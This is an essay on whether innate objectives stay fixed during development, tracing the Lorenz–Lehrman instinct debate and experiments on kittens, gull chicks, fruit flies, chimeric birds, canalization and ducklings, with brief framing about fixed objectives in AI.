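# Do innate objectives stay fixed once a learning system develops around them?

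## What "innate" and "fixed" mean, and how the dispute over instinct began

An innate objective is a goal or preference that a learning system has before the relevant learning starts. It comes from genes in an animal and from designers in a machine. Animal examples include hunger, the pain of a burn and a newborn's liking for sweet things. Ethologists, who study behaviour as an evolved trait, and comparative psychologists have argued since the early 1950s over whether such objectives are fixed or whether each animal builds them anew as it grows. The dispute is now relevant to AI because some researchers want to give machines fixed objectives and cite animal instincts as the model.

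In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz (1965) described how a greylag gosling comes to follow its mother. Just after hatching, the gosling reacts to any object that answers its distress call with rhythmic sounds, within a wide range of pitch. When it leaves the nest, it follows its mother, or whatever dummy answered its call. By then it can tell her from a human, but it will still follow any other goose. A few days later it follows only her, and it prefers her distant call to that of another mother goose much closer by. A gosling that attached itself to a human in those first hours refuses to follow a goose, yet it treats a slight young girl and a big old man with a beard as the same.

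Before the learning began, the gosling already had the distress call, the readiness to respond to rhythmic sound, and the tendency to stay with whatever answered. But a gosling has no inborn picture of its mother and has to get one from its first days of life. So it is not obvious whether "stay close to your mother" counts as an innate objective. Nearly every normally raised gosling ends up with it, and it plainly helps the gosling survive, but the gosling learns from experience who its mother is.

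### Four things that can stay fixed

A learner's reward function, learned values and policy are three separate parts. For example, a person moves to a new town and tries the bakery on the corner. The pastry is sweet, and the pleasure of sweetness comes from circuits the person had long before the move. Those circuits belong to the person's reward function, the rule that scores what happens to a learner as good or bad. After a few visits, the sight of the bakery's awning is pleasant too. This is a learned value, the learner's estimate from experience of how much reward a situation or action leads to. The person also now turns left out of the front door each morning, toward the bakery. That turn is part of the person's policy, the acquired mapping from situations to actions.

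These parts can change independently. Suppose the baker retires and the pastry gets worse. The person still likes sugar as much as before, but the awning loses its appeal over a week or two, and the left turn may persist for a while out of habit.

"The objective stayed fixed" can therefore mean at least four things:

- The wiring of the reward function is unchanged: the same circuits score events by the same rule as before.
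- The triggers are unchanged: the same stimuli set those circuits off.
- The learned values are unchanged: the learner still seeks and avoids the same things.
- The behaviour is unchanged: the learner does the same things in the same situations.

Wiring and triggers are the easiest pair to confuse. Suppose that an inborn circuit makes closeness comforting to a gosling. The circuit might stay the same through the first week while its effective trigger narrows from anything that calls rhythmically to one particular goose. Two goslings with identical circuits, one raised by a goose and one by a human, come to value different companions, yet both follow their companion in much the same way, so their behaviour matches although their values differ. The following stops when the birds grow up, whether or not the circuit has changed, so a claim of fixity can be true of one item on the list and false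 of the other three.

### Lorenz's early theory

Lorenz at first thought that what was fixed in an instinct was behaviour. Many psychologists of the 1920s and 1930s, including William McDougall, thought of an instinct as a drive towards a goal, which the animal could pursue by varied and improvable means. Lorenz, who had trained as an anatomist, divided behaviour into much smaller units (Brigandt 2004, *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*). For him an instinct was a bodily movement that one could film, such as the way a bird of a given species moves its neck and beak to catch an insect. On his account, no goal inside the animal explained the movement, and a bird builds a nest without any representation of a nest. The sight of material triggers grasping, grasping leads to the movement that works the material in, and the bird is then ready to react to the next piece. Lorenz emphasised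 what he called vacuum activities, in which a bird makes its insect-catching movement with no insect present. He reasoned that if the movement can occur without its purpose, the purpose cannot be what produces it.

Lorenz's theory allowed no transition between innate and learned behaviour. It held that experience does not refine an instinct during an animal's life, and that flexible behaviour does not evolve from instincts over generations. Nearly all other believers in instinct thought that practice shaped it. In 1935 Lorenz could name only one other zoologist, Elliot Howard, who denied that experience had any influence on instinct.

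Lorenz had two explanations for why animals' behaviour improves. The first was intercalation, the idea that behaviour is a chain in which rigid inborn links alternate with learned ones, so the chain can be flexible even though the inborn links are not. The second was maturation, the idea that a movement may improve with age because it is growing, as an organ does, without any learning. Together these ideas made the theory hard to refute, because if an instinct seemed to change with experience, a defender could always attribute the change to a neighbouring learned link or to growth.

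The early ethologists' leading example of instinct was egg-rolling. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest reaches out, hooks the egg with its bill and pulls it back. Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* notes that every member of the species does this in essentially the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists four marks by which the early ethologists recognised innate behaviour: it is constant in form, is typical of the species, develops in animals raised in isolation, and appears fully formed in animals that have had no chance to practise it. They tested for the last two with deprivation experiments. An experimenter might raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If it sang the normal song in spring, the ethologists called the song innate.

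### Lehrman's critique

In 1953 Daniel Lehrman, an American comparative psychologist, published "A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior". He accepted that inexperienced animals produce stereotyped, species-typical behaviour, but he objected that calling the behaviour innate explains nothing about how it develops.

A fertilised egg does not contain pecking or egg-rolling in any form. Such behaviour develops in steps. At each one, the organism's existing structures and activities interact with its surroundings to produce new ones. Calling a behaviour "innate" describes the result of this process and discourages people from studying the steps. Lehrman's best-known illustration came from the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had proposed that a chick's pecking owes something to the way its heartbeat moves its head inside the egg. Only studying the embryo could show whether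 Kuo was right, and calling pecking innate gave nobody a reason to do so.

Lehrman also criticized the inference that a behavior is innate if it develops in an animal raised in isolation. An animal deprived of one kind of experience still has others. A bird alone in a soundproof box still hears itself, moves its own limbs and feels its own weight. If it then sings normally, the experimenter can conclude that it did not need to hear other birds to develop the song, but not that the song develops from within.

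Ethologists themselves found it difficult to deprive an animal of a particular kind of experience. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt wanted to raise rats that had never handled solid objects, to see whether they could still build nests. But the rats used their own tails as substitute nest material, so the experiment had to use rats without tails, Lorenz reports.

Lehrman was right about the inference, and Niko Tinbergen, the other founder of ethology, soon said so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1963 Tinbergen held that one can state the result of a deprivation experiment only negatively, and he called the application of "innate" to behaviour "heuristically harmful". But Lehrman had asked how behaviour develops in the individual, and had said much less about why the result fits the world the animal will live in. If pecking is only an after-effect of a heartbeat, then it is,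 as Browne puts it, a happy coincidence that pecking is useful to the chick.

The two camps talked past each other on this point in Paris in 1954, at a small conference on instinct organised by the Singer-Polignac Foundation. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) republished part of the debate. Lorenz presented his strongest cases for innate behaviour. Certain flies that hatch without a proper head still make the usual eye-cleaning movements where their eyes should be. Salamander limbs transplanted to the opposite side of the body kept their original pattern of movement for life. Lorenz asked what would be innate if these movements were not. T. C. Schneirla, who had supervised Lehrman's doctorate, answered that nobody could say until someone had studied the earlier stages of development, including the embryo. He thought the real problem was how behaviour develops, and that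 sorting it into innate and acquired was a pseudo-problem. Of the ethologists present, Desmond Morris came closest to agreeing with him.

### Lorenz's 1965 reply

Lorenz gave his full answer in the 1965 book. He now accepted that no behaviour is innate as a whole, since every trait needs an environment in which to develop. Instead, he said, the information that fits a trait to its surroundings can be innate. He argued that this information can come only from natural selection acting on an organism's ancestors or from the organism's own experience.

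Lorenz's standard example was the male stickleback, a small fish that attacks objects with red undersides, as rival males have. To grow up able to do this, the fish needs oxygen, food and light on its retina, among other things, but none of these contains the information that a rival is red underneath. The deprivation experiment is therefore narrowed to withholding only that information and seeing whether the fish still attacks objects with red undersides. If it does, it did not need to learn the information. *How not to identify innate behaviors* cites Lorenz's own admission that a failure to attack does not prove that the response depends on learning, because the fish may have missed some condition of normal growth or the test may have lacked the stimulus that triggers the response.

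This part of the reply has problems. The stickleback result is shaky, since Mameli and Bateson (2006) point out in *Innateness and the sciences* that the famous red-belly experiment has not replicated. Lehrman raised a more general problem in 1970. Lorenz needs a clear distinction between experience that carries information and experience that merely keeps development going, and many real cases fall between the two. For example, a duckling recognises its mother's call better if it has heard its own, quite different call inside the egg, and it is hard to say which kind of experience that is.

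The book's argument about learning is stronger and does not depend on the stickleback. Psychologists had treated learning as the alternative to instinct. Lorenz asked why learning does an animal any good. Experience could change a nervous system in countless ways, and an arbitrary change is very unlikely to suit the circumstance that caused it. Yet learning usually leaves behaviour better suited to the animal's survival, so some process must strengthen useful behaviours and weaken harmful ones. An animal could perhaps learn such a process, but only if an earlier one guided that learning, so the first must have been present before the animal learned anything. If that first process favours survival, the animal's own experience cannot be the reason, which leaves natural selection.

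Lorenz therefore redefined the innate as "what must be in existence before all individual learning" for learning to be possible, rather than merely whatever is unlearned. He presented this as a paraphrase of Kant on a priori knowledge.

Eibl-Eibesfeldt's rats show what he had in mind. When first given nest material, they ran out, grabbed it, carried it back, heaped it and patted it smooth, and in slow-motion film these movements were indistinguishable from those of experienced rats. But they made the movements in the wrong order and at the wrong time. A rat that had brought in two or three strips of paper would make the heaping movement in the air an inch or so above them, which experienced rats never do. Lorenz thought that the movement feels right to the rat only when it has a heap of the proper height to push against, and that the absence of this feedback trains it to wait. The American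 zoologist Wallace Craig had described something similar much earlier in a young dove, which does not recognise a nest at sight but tries it as it has tried other places, and finds it satisfying in a way that no other place has been.

Lorenz credited Lehrman with pushing him to this view. He had once mocked the heartbeat theory of pecking for needing an "innate schoolmarm" to make sure the embryo learned something useful. Later he saw that the same criticism applied to him, because ethologists had been using "learning" as a label for whatever they had not analysed and had never asked what made learning work.

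This argument moves the claim of innateness from the policy to the reward function. In the 1930s Lorenz had said that the movement is inborn and experience cannot change it. In 1965 he still believed that of many movements, including the rat's heaping, but the new argument would hold even for an animal with no fixed movements. An animal that learned every action by trial and error would need an inborn standard for scoring its trials more than any other animal. The new argument also brings back something like a goal, which the early theory was designed to exclude.

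The argument proves that some evaluation has to come before learning, but this inborn standard need not be accurate. Lorenz reports that birds short of calcium peck at anything white, hard and crumbling, and that he had known birds to poison themselves with carbide in this way. The evaluation relies on a proxy, a simple feature that usually accompanies what the animal needs.

Learning can also change a response that existed before it. Lorenz himself grants that inborn responses can fade. A young bird takes fright at anything that moves, then stops reacting to swaying branches and falling leaves while staying just as alert to other movements. On the list given earlier, a trigger has changed. Lorenz expected the underlying mechanism to resist change because the one a praying mantis uses to aim its strike is so intricate that random changes from experience would ruin it, so evolution should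 confine learning to particular parts of the mechanism. That is plausible for a mantis's aim but much less persuasive for something like the strength of a liking for salt, which could change a lot in either direction without breaking anything. Lehrman's original point applies here as well, because the circuits that do the evaluating also have to develop.

### Four senses of "innate"

Much of the trouble comes from the word "innate". Mameli and Bateson examined 26 candidate definitions and found problems with all of them. Four ideas are central to the dispute over instinct: that a trait is unlearned, that it is species-typical (found in nearly all normally raised members of the species), that natural selection has adapted it to some function, and that it resists change. People tend to assume that a trait with one of these properties has the others. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has similarly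 complained that different people mean different things by "innate".

Many species-typical traits are learned. In many songbirds, every normal male sings the song of his species, but he must first hear it from other birds. Nearly everyone believes that water is a liquid, and children learn this from their experience with water.

Adaptations can also be learned. Ospreys snatch live fish from the water's surface with their talons, a skill that is typical of the species but takes each bird a long and complicated apprenticeship to learn. If a mutation once made some ospreys learn it more readily, and those birds left more young, natural selection would have spread fish-catching through the population, with each generation still having to learn it. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, calls it highly unreliable to infer that a trait does not depend on learning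 because it is an adaptation. An adaptation also need not be typical of its species. Queen bees are as much a product of selection as workers, but they are a small minority, and a larva's diet determines which of the two it becomes.

Resistance to change does not always accompany the other properties associated with innateness. Some learned traits are hard to change. For example, a bird that has learned to recognise its parents by imprinting keeps that recognition despite later experience, and human food preferences are hard to shift once established. The human smile, by contrast, appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week of life, but company and culture then reshape it a great deal. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of the Egyptian vulture, which will break an ostrich egg with a stone the first time it meets the two together, but gives up if the eggs keep turning out to be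 empty.

Genetic diseases show that a trait can be unlearned and still lack nearly all the other properties associated with "innate". Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, is not learned, but it is rare and has no function, and a suitable diet prevents its symptoms.

These distinctions matter because arguments about instinct often shift from one sense to another. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained of a writer who posited an instinct of pugnacity and then inferred that there would always be wars. Even if people have an evolved tendency to fight, that tendency might still be changeable.

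Lorenz's argument establishes that part of the evaluator is unlearned, and makes it very likely that selection adapted that part to some function. Only experiments on development and learning can settle whether it resists change. Likewise, an objective that a designer installs in a machine before training is unlearned, but that alone does not make it permanent.

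## How species-typical behaviour is built during development

To study how a behaviour develops, researchers can change an animal's upbringing while leaving its genes and cells alone, or do the reverse. They have usually found that whatever they changed matters, so both sides in the dispute over instinct could point to good experiments. The findings are compatible because one behaviour can depend on both experience and biological makeup.

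### Kittens and gull chicks

In *The Genesis of the Cat's Responses to the Rat* (1930), Zing-Yang Kuo, whose account of pecking Lehrman had borrowed, tested the common view that cats kill rats by instinct. He raised some kittens with mothers that killed rats in front of them, some alone, and some in a cage with a rat. Of the 21 kittens that saw their mothers kill, 18 became rat-killers. Of the 20 that grew up alone, 9 did. Of the 18 that lived with a rat, only 3 did, and none of those 3 killed the rat it had lived with.

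Kuo then let the kittens that had not killed rats watch adult cats do it. Nine of the 11 raised alone began to kill rats, but only one of the 15 raised with a rat did. This result is more convincing than the first because the difference is too large for chance to explain. Chance could explain the earlier difference, between 9 of 20 kittens raised alone and 3 of 18 raised with a rat.

Kuo found that nine kittens killed rats although no cat had ever shown them how, so a kitten must bring much of the behaviour with it, probably including a readiness to chase and bite small things that run. But a kitten's early company had a large effect on whether it treated rats as prey, and the effect persisted when the kitten later saw other cats kill. Kuo went too far in arguing that a kitten's history decides whether it kills rats, fears them or plays with them, and that psychology should drop the concept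 of instinct.

Jack Hailman, an American ethologist, found that experience plays a subtle part in a behaviour that ethologists had long used as a textbook example of instinct. A gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, and the parent then brings up food. For *The Ontogeny of an Instinct* (1967), Hailman showed laughing gull chicks a card with a picture of a gull's head and marked where each peck landed. Newly hatched chicks hit the bill about a third of the time. After two days in the nest, they hit it more than three-quarters of the time. Chicks kept in the dark and fed by hand were less accurate than nest-raised chicks of the same age, so growth alone does not explain the improvement.

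Chicks also become more selective about what they peck. A newly hatched laughing gull pecks about as readily at a model of a herring gull, which has a white head and a yellow bill, as at a model of its own black-headed, red-billed parent. By about a week of age, chicks from the nest strongly prefer the model of their own species. When Hailman rewarded new chicks with food for pecking at one of the models, they came to prefer that model, whichever it was. The chick hatches with a tendency to peck at something narrow and upright that moves from side to side, preferably red. This is a proxy for a parent's bill, and little else in a gull's nest fits the description.

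### Kuo's account of pecking

Kuo also traced the domestic chick's peck to events inside the egg. He made windows in eggshells and watched the embryos. Early in incubation, the embryo's head rests on its chest and is moved by the heartbeat. About a day later, the head bends actively in response to touch. Over the following days, the beak begins to open and close as the head nods, fluid enters the throat, and the embryo swallows. By hatching, the forward head thrust, beak opening and swallow that make up a peck have occurred together many times. Lehrman valued the account because in it each step leads to the next without anything in the embryo that resembles an instinct to eat.

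The embryologist Viktor Hamburger showed that a chick embryo starts moving at about three and a half days but does not react to touch until about the seventh day. Its movements before then cannot be responses to anything it feels, which contradicts the account's assumption that an embryo's movements begin as responses to stimulation.

Hamburger, Wenger and Oppenheim went further in *Motility in the Chick Embryo in the Absence of Sensory Input* (1966). In two-day embryos, they removed a stretch of spinal cord above the legs to cut the leg region off from the brain. They also removed the back half of the cord in the leg region, along with the cells that would have formed the sensory nerves, so the legs could feel nothing. Until about the fifteenth day, they still moved in the same bursts as the legs of embryos that had lost only the upper stretch of cord, and about as much. After that, the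 operated tissue began to degenerate. In the same year, Oppenheim reported that the embryo's movements also do not depend on rhythmic contractions of the amnion, the membrane around it. Kuo had counted these contractions among the sources of stimulation.

These experiments studied leg movements, so they do not test pecking directly. But they remove the main reason for believing Kuo's account. The spinal cord generates movement by itself before the senses are connected, so a chick does not need to learn nodding from its heartbeat.

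Part of the argument still holds, because movement in the egg does affect development. In a 1962 experiment, Drachman and Coulombre paralysed chick embryos for a day or two, and the birds developed stiff, fused joints. The embryo's own activity therefore helps to build the body that later pecks. Lehrman was also right to say that only a study of the embryo could show whether Kuo was correct. Hamburger did that study, and his findings were closer to Lorenz's view than to Lehrman's.

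### Inputs that the environment always supplies

Hailman's work on gulls raises the question of why natural selection would leave any of a chick's pecking skill to experience. Pecking accurately at the right bill is so useful that one might expect the whole skill to be present at hatching.

The human need for vitamin C is a helpful comparison. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot, because the gene for the last step no longer works. Our ancestors ate enough fruit and leaves that losing the gene did them little or no harm, and the loss spread. The presence of vitamin C in the blood is universal among healthy humans, yet it depends entirely on diet.

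Behaviour can evolve in the same way. Suppose every nest for a million years has contained a parent with a red bill and food. A chick that starts with a rough tendency to peck at upright moving things, and then learns from what feeds it, will end up pecking at the right target in every one of those nests. A mutation that added a detailed inborn picture of the parent would bring little benefit. Learning can even produce better aim than an inborn programme could, because good aim depends on how far apart the chick's eyes are, how long its neck is and how steadily it stands. These vary between chicks and change from day to day, and practice adjusts each chick's aim to its own body. The psychologist William Greenough and his colleagues called this kind of development "experience-expectant", because the nervous system relies on input that nearly every member of the species will receive in order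 to develop.

An outcome can therefore be universal and still depend on experience. The dependence shows only when someone removes the input or the environment changes. Artificial incubation routinely removes one such input, because an egg in an incubator hears no hen. *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens* cites evidence from several bird species that sounds heard in the egg affect how well chicks later respond to the calls of their species. Some of these sounds also change later responses to other kinds of call, which simple association would not explain.

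Some of these inputs come from the animal itself, as an embryo's movements do, and isolating the animal leaves them in place.

### Fruit flies without *fruitless*

In the fruit fly, geneticists can remove one gene and watch what experience does in its absence. A male fly that has never met another fly will court the first female he meets. His courtship depends on a gene called *fruitless*, which has a male-specific product in about 2,000 neurons that link the senses to the muscles. *Generation and characterization of fruitless P1 promoter mutant in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that males without this product took more than six times as long to begin courting, courted about 80 times less, and never mated during an hour with a female. Biologists came to regard *fruitless* as a master gene that switches courtship on.

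In *Genetic identification and separation of innate and experience-dependent courtship behaviors in Drosophila* (2014), however, Pan and Baker found that males without the male product of *fruitless* did not court if they had lived alone, but did after living in a group. They courted the kind of fly they had lived with, whether male, female or of another species, and kept the habit for at least a week. Females do not perform male courtship, so a male that had lived with females had nobody to imitate. Living in the group seems to have made him ready to court and determined which flies he courted, while the movements came from circuits he already had. Those circuits depend on a second gene, *doublesex*. A later study, summarised in Neuroscience News' *How genes control courtship and aggression*, also found that *doublesex* provides neurons that carry out courtship, and that *fruitless* strengthens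 courtship towards females.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *fruitless tunes functional flexibility of courtship circuitry during development*, studied when the gene *fruitless* acts. They bred flies in which warmth suppresses the gene, kept them at 18°C, and moved each batch to 30°C for two days at one of nine stages, from embryo to new adult. They then tested 24 adult males from each batch with females. Males whose *fruitless* was suppressed around the start of pupation, when the larva begins turning into an adult, spent less than 10% of the test courting, and none mated. Suppression just before or just after that stage caused partial deficits. Males whose *fruitless* was suppressed as new adults courted for more than 80% of the time.

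The anatomy showed the same pattern. Certain taste neurons in males normally grow across the midline of the nerve cord. They failed to cross in every male that had lost *fruitless* activity at the critical stage and in 60% of those that lost it at the next stage, but they crossed normally in males that lost it later. The gene's activity recovers slowly after the flies cool down, so the limits of this period are approximate. Still, the experiment shows that *fruitless* helps to assemble a circuit before the fly has met any other adult, and that the adult can then court females without the gene's activity. The word "innate" blurs this difference between building a circuit and using it. The gene also has a role in adulthood, because males that lost its activity only as adults began to court other males in groups.

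Chen and colleagues also compared males that differed in how much *fruitless* activity they had and where. The courting figures in the table are the share of a ten-minute test that a single male spent courting. The chaining figures are the share of time in which at least three males in a group of eight courted together.

| *fruitless* activity | Courts females | Courts males | Chaining after 3 hours | Chaining after 3 days |
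|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | over 80% | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | rarely | rarely | none | intense |
| Reduced to about 40% everywhere | about 5% | over 50% | high | high |
| Reduced in the brain only | 57% | 16% | 9% | 69% |
| Reduced outside the brain only | 86% | 83% | 93% | 20% |

Normal males did not start courting other males even after three days crowded together. Males with no *fruitless* activity had almost no inborn courtship target and acquired one from the flies around them. This evidence suggests that the gene makes a flexible circuit less flexible, with the benefit that males readily court females at the first meeting. The paper suggests that evolution could make a species' courtship more or less flexible by changing how strongly the gene is active.

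The males with about 40% of the normal level had a strong preference for males, not a weaker version of the normal preference for females. They had this preference without any social experience, so an inborn preference can be strong even when it is directed at something other than its usual target.

Learning also affects flies whose *fruitless* gene is intact. Male flies make a courtship song by vibrating a wing. In *Auditory experience controls the maturation of song discrimination and sexual response*, Li, Ishimoto and Kamikouchi found that hearing the species' song while young changes which songs flies of both sexes respond to as adults. Biologists had assumed that the response to courtship song needs no experience.

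Researchers have begun to follow the same process in mammals. The preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain, contains neurons that govern thirst, hunger and social behaviour. Harvard MCB's *The Development of Instincts at the Single Cell Level* describes how Harris Kaplan, Catherine Dulac and colleagues tracked its cell types through early life in mice. In mice with a disabled vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals, they found that some of these cell types matured on a different schedule. Sensory input therefore seems to help determine when even the neurons behind basic drives mature.

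### Quail brain tissue in chickens

The strongest evidence for inborn specification comes from birds whose brains contain tissue from two species. In *Application of the quail-chick chimera system to the study of brain development*, Balaban, Teillet and Le Douarin (1988) took chicken embryos and replaced parts of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, with the same parts from Japanese quail. They operated very early, when the embryos had 8 to 15 pairs of somites, the blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscle. The chicks hatched with brains in which the quail and chicken regions had joined.

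The team first looked at crowing, which differs clearly between chickens and quail. Normally only adult males crow, but testosterone makes chicks of either sex crow within a day or two of hatching. *Brain switching* (Balaban, 2005) reviews the results. Chickens with quail tissue in the rear part of the midbrain crowed with the timing of a quail. Quail tissue in the forebrain did not change the crow. Transplants between two chickens did not change it either, so surgery alone was not the cause. The team could not do large transplants from chickens to quail, because a chicken's brain tissue grows too big for a quail's skull.

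Later experiments transferred the quail's head movements to chickens without transferring its crow. A chicken raises its head before it crows and holds it still, while a quail bobs its head up and down in a set sequence. Chickens with quail tissue at the back of the brainstem bobbed like quail but crowed like ordinary chickens. The bobbing fitted the length of each bird's crow, and it never appeared when the birds yawned, ate or drank, even though the transplanted region controls neck muscles that those actions also use. Evolution had changed the sound and the movement in separate parts of the brain, whereas biologists had commonly believed that species differences in such complex behaviours came from changes to higher control areas.

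These are changes to behaviour, but a further experiment changed what the bird approaches, which is closer to an objective. A hen or a quail mother gives a special call when danger is near, and her young rush towards it. Balaban's group hatched chicks and quail that had never heard an adult bird, then played them the calls of both species at once. Most birds preferred their own species' call, a minority had no preference, and none reliably preferred the other species' call. Average preferences did not change with age or with repeated exposure to both calls.

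Kevin Long, Grace Kennedy and Balaban then transplanted quail tissue into different parts of the chicken brain to find the region responsible. Every chicken that received quail tissue in one region, which covers the front of the midbrain and extends into the area next to it, approached the quail call. This region does not appear to be part of the main hearing pathway. The birds' own voices did not change along with their preference, so hearing themselves is unlikely to explain the result. Young of both species run to a calling mother, so the transplant changed only which call triggers that response.

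A preference like this can strongly affect later learning. Balaban's adviser, Peter Marler, played the songs of two related sparrow species to young birds of both. All the birds heard both songs equally, but each species tended to learn its own. Marler proposed that a crude inborn template directs the young bird's attention, and that fairly general learning then fills in the song. If he is right, two species with similar learning abilities could develop very different adult brains because they attended to different things early on.

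The experiment shows that a difference between cells caused a difference between birds that grew up in the same conditions. It does not show that the transplanted cells contained the complete preference or that the conditions were unnecessary. The quail cells developed inside a chicken embryo and had to connect with chicken neurons. As a group, the resulting birds preferred the quail call more strongly than ordinary quail do, which Balaban thinks may reflect the different speeds at which cells of the two species mature. The influence of the surroundings is easier to see when the species are less alike. *Interspecies Avian Brain Chimeras Reveal That Large Brain Size Differences Are Influenced by Cell-Interdependent Processes* reports that the rest of the embryo affected the growth of zebra finch forebrains in quail. The tissue reached a larger size at an earlier age than it would have in a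 finch.

A transplant can also change behaviour indirectly. Manfred Gahr gave male quail the forebrains of females, and as adults they showed no interest in mating. Their testes had shrunk, which Gahr attributes to the female tissue sending too weak a hormonal signal to keep them working. The transplant may therefore have suppressed mating through the testes, rather than by replacing a male drive with a female one.

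### What an isolation experiment can show

*Daniel Sanford Lehrman* (Rosenblatt, 1995) quotes a 1970 passage in which Lehrman wrote that no crucial experiment could make either side of the dispute give up its view, because the two sides used words differently and disagreed about which problems were interesting. He was probably right that no experiment could settle whether behaviour is "innate", but experiments have made more progress on narrower questions. Hamburger's operations, for example, counted heavily against one account of how pecking begins.

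Isolation experiments are a good way to test whether an animal needs one particular experience to develop a behaviour, which is the narrow question Lorenz came to ask. They show that normal male flies raised alone can court females, and that kittens can kill rats without having seen one killed.

Even when an animal raised without some experience still develops a behaviour, that experience could have affected it. Flies that have never heard song still court, but hearing song in youth changes what they respond to as adults. When the behaviour fails to appear, the result is harder to interpret, as Lorenz admitted. Males without *fruitless* activity seemed to have lost the ability to court when they were kept alone, but Pan and Baker found that they courted after being kept in groups.

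Isolation experiments do not test whether a behaviour resists change, because they remove an influence rather than add one that pushes the other way. If Kuo had raised kittens only in isolation, he would have learned that nearly half of them kill rats untaught, but not how easily living with a rat might prevent it. Behaviours differ in how well they resist a contrary influence. A normal male fly does not begin courting males after three days among them, and hearing both species' calls equally does not shift the average chick's preference, but sharing a cage with a single rat suppressed rat-killing in Kuo's kittens.

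## Canalization: how development holds an outcome constant

Kuo's kittens and the flies kept among males differed in how well their behaviour resisted a contrary influence. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington named this kind of resistance canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbances.

Waddington observed that animals of a wild species look much more alike than animals of most mutant strains do, even though wild animals carry many genetic differences and grow up in varied conditions. He concluded that normal development corrects for small disturbances.

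### The landscape

Waddington's best-known picture of canalization, published in full in 1957, is a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. The ball is a developing part of an embryo, and each valley leads to one end state. Stanford University gives the example of a butterfly, where the branch the ball takes at a fork determines whether a forewing or a hindwing forms. If a nudge sends the ball partway up the side of its valley, it rolls back. A deeper valley requires a harder push to send the ball over the ridge into the next one.

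A second drawing shows the underside of the hillside, where ropes run from the surface to pegs that stand for genes. Many ropes shape each valley, so changing one gene usually alters the valley only a little.

The picture leaves out what pushes the ball back. Gottlieb (1991), in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, called canalization an empty metaphor that psychologists had adopted as a new name for "innate". The word has also had several meanings. Kuo used it for the narrowing of an animal's possible behaviours as the animal grows up, and Dworkin (2005) found little or no consensus among biologists about how to define it.

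Biologists have since found something like the valleys in real embryos. In the early fruit fly, a network of genes marks out the future body segments. *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* attributes the network's reliability to attractors, states that a system moves towards from many starting points.

### Reaction norms

A reaction norm is a curve that shows the trait value one genotype produces in each environment. If the trait is canalized against environmental change, the curve is flat.

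Gottlieb describes a strain of rats that researchers use to study high blood pressure. Pups of this strain develop the condition when their own mothers nurse them, but not when ordinary rats do. Ordinary pups stay healthy with either kind of mother, so only the ordinary rats have a flat reaction norm across these two environments. Someone who had only seen the strain raised by its own mothers could easily have concluded that its high blood pressure was genetically fixed.

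Two genotypes can also have parallel sloping curves, so that each genotype's trait changes with the environment but the difference between them stays the same. If the curves cross, the genotype with the higher trait value in one environment has the lower value in another. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that real reaction norms are unlikely to be parallel.

A flat curve shows that the outcome is constant only across the environments tested. An animal that grows to the same size at every temperature might still grow differently at high altitude. Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, adds that a standard reaction norm compares animals that each spent their whole development in one constant environment, so it does not show what happens if conditions fluctuate during growth.

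### An illustration with one equation

A simple equation shows how a trait can resist disturbance and then change suddenly. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular organism. Suppose that a trait x develops according to

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes and h is a steady push from the environment. Development ends when the rate reaches zero.

With no push, the rate is zero at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. The states at 1 and −1 are stable. If x is slightly above 1, the rate is negative and x falls back to 1; if it is slightly below, the rate is positive and x rises back to 1. The state at 0 is unstable and acts as the ridge between two valleys. The table shows what happens to a trait that starts at 1 as the push becomes stronger.

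| Push (h) | Where x settles | Position of the ridge | Distance from the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | none | none |

The upper valley disappears at a push of about −0.385, because the restoring part of the equation, x − x³, is never larger than about 0.385 for positive x. A stronger negative push makes x fall into the lower valley.

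An experimenter who tested pushes of 0, −0.2 and −0.3 would see a gentle decline and might predict a value of about 0.7 at −0.4. The actual value is −1.16. Buffering hides the approach to this sudden change, because by −0.3 the trait has lost only about a fifth of its value, while its distance from the ridge has shrunk by more than half.

When the push is removed, x settles at −1, so the original trait does not return. Bringing x back to the upper valley would require a push of more than about 0.385 in the other direction.

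More realistic models can behave similarly. In the simulated gene networks of *Plasticity-led and mutation-led evolutions are different modes of the same developmental gene*, development was robust when the environment changed a little and susceptible to disturbance when it changed a lot.

### Ducklings that cannot hear themselves

Gottlieb, an American developmental psychologist, showed that ordinary experience can help shape the valleys in Waddington's landscape. In the usual reading, genes shape the valleys and the environment supplies the disturbances.

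A mallard duckling hatched in an incubator has never heard a hen, yet when it hears the calls of a mallard hen and a wood duck hen at the same time, it approaches the mallard's. It recognises the call by its rhythm of about four notes a second. Early ethologists would have called this preference innate.

Even in an incubator, a duckling hears itself and its siblings, starting before it hatches. To a human ear, these sounds are nothing like a hen's call, but they share some of its acoustic features. When Gottlieb silenced mallard embryos and kept them from hearing their siblings, the hatched ducklings responded to the calls of other species as readily as to the mallard's. They needed to hear embryonic sounds before hatching. Hearing those sounds after hatching had no effect, and the sounds that ducklings make later lack the right features.

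Gottlieb next asked whether silenced ducklings could learn to prefer another species' call. In 1987 he reported that they could learn to prefer a chicken's call or a wood duck's, but he had tested them only with those two calls. Silenced ducklings exposed to a chicken's call could come to prefer it even when a mallard's was also playing, which he had not expected. Ducklings that had heard the normal sounds of their own species did not make this switch.

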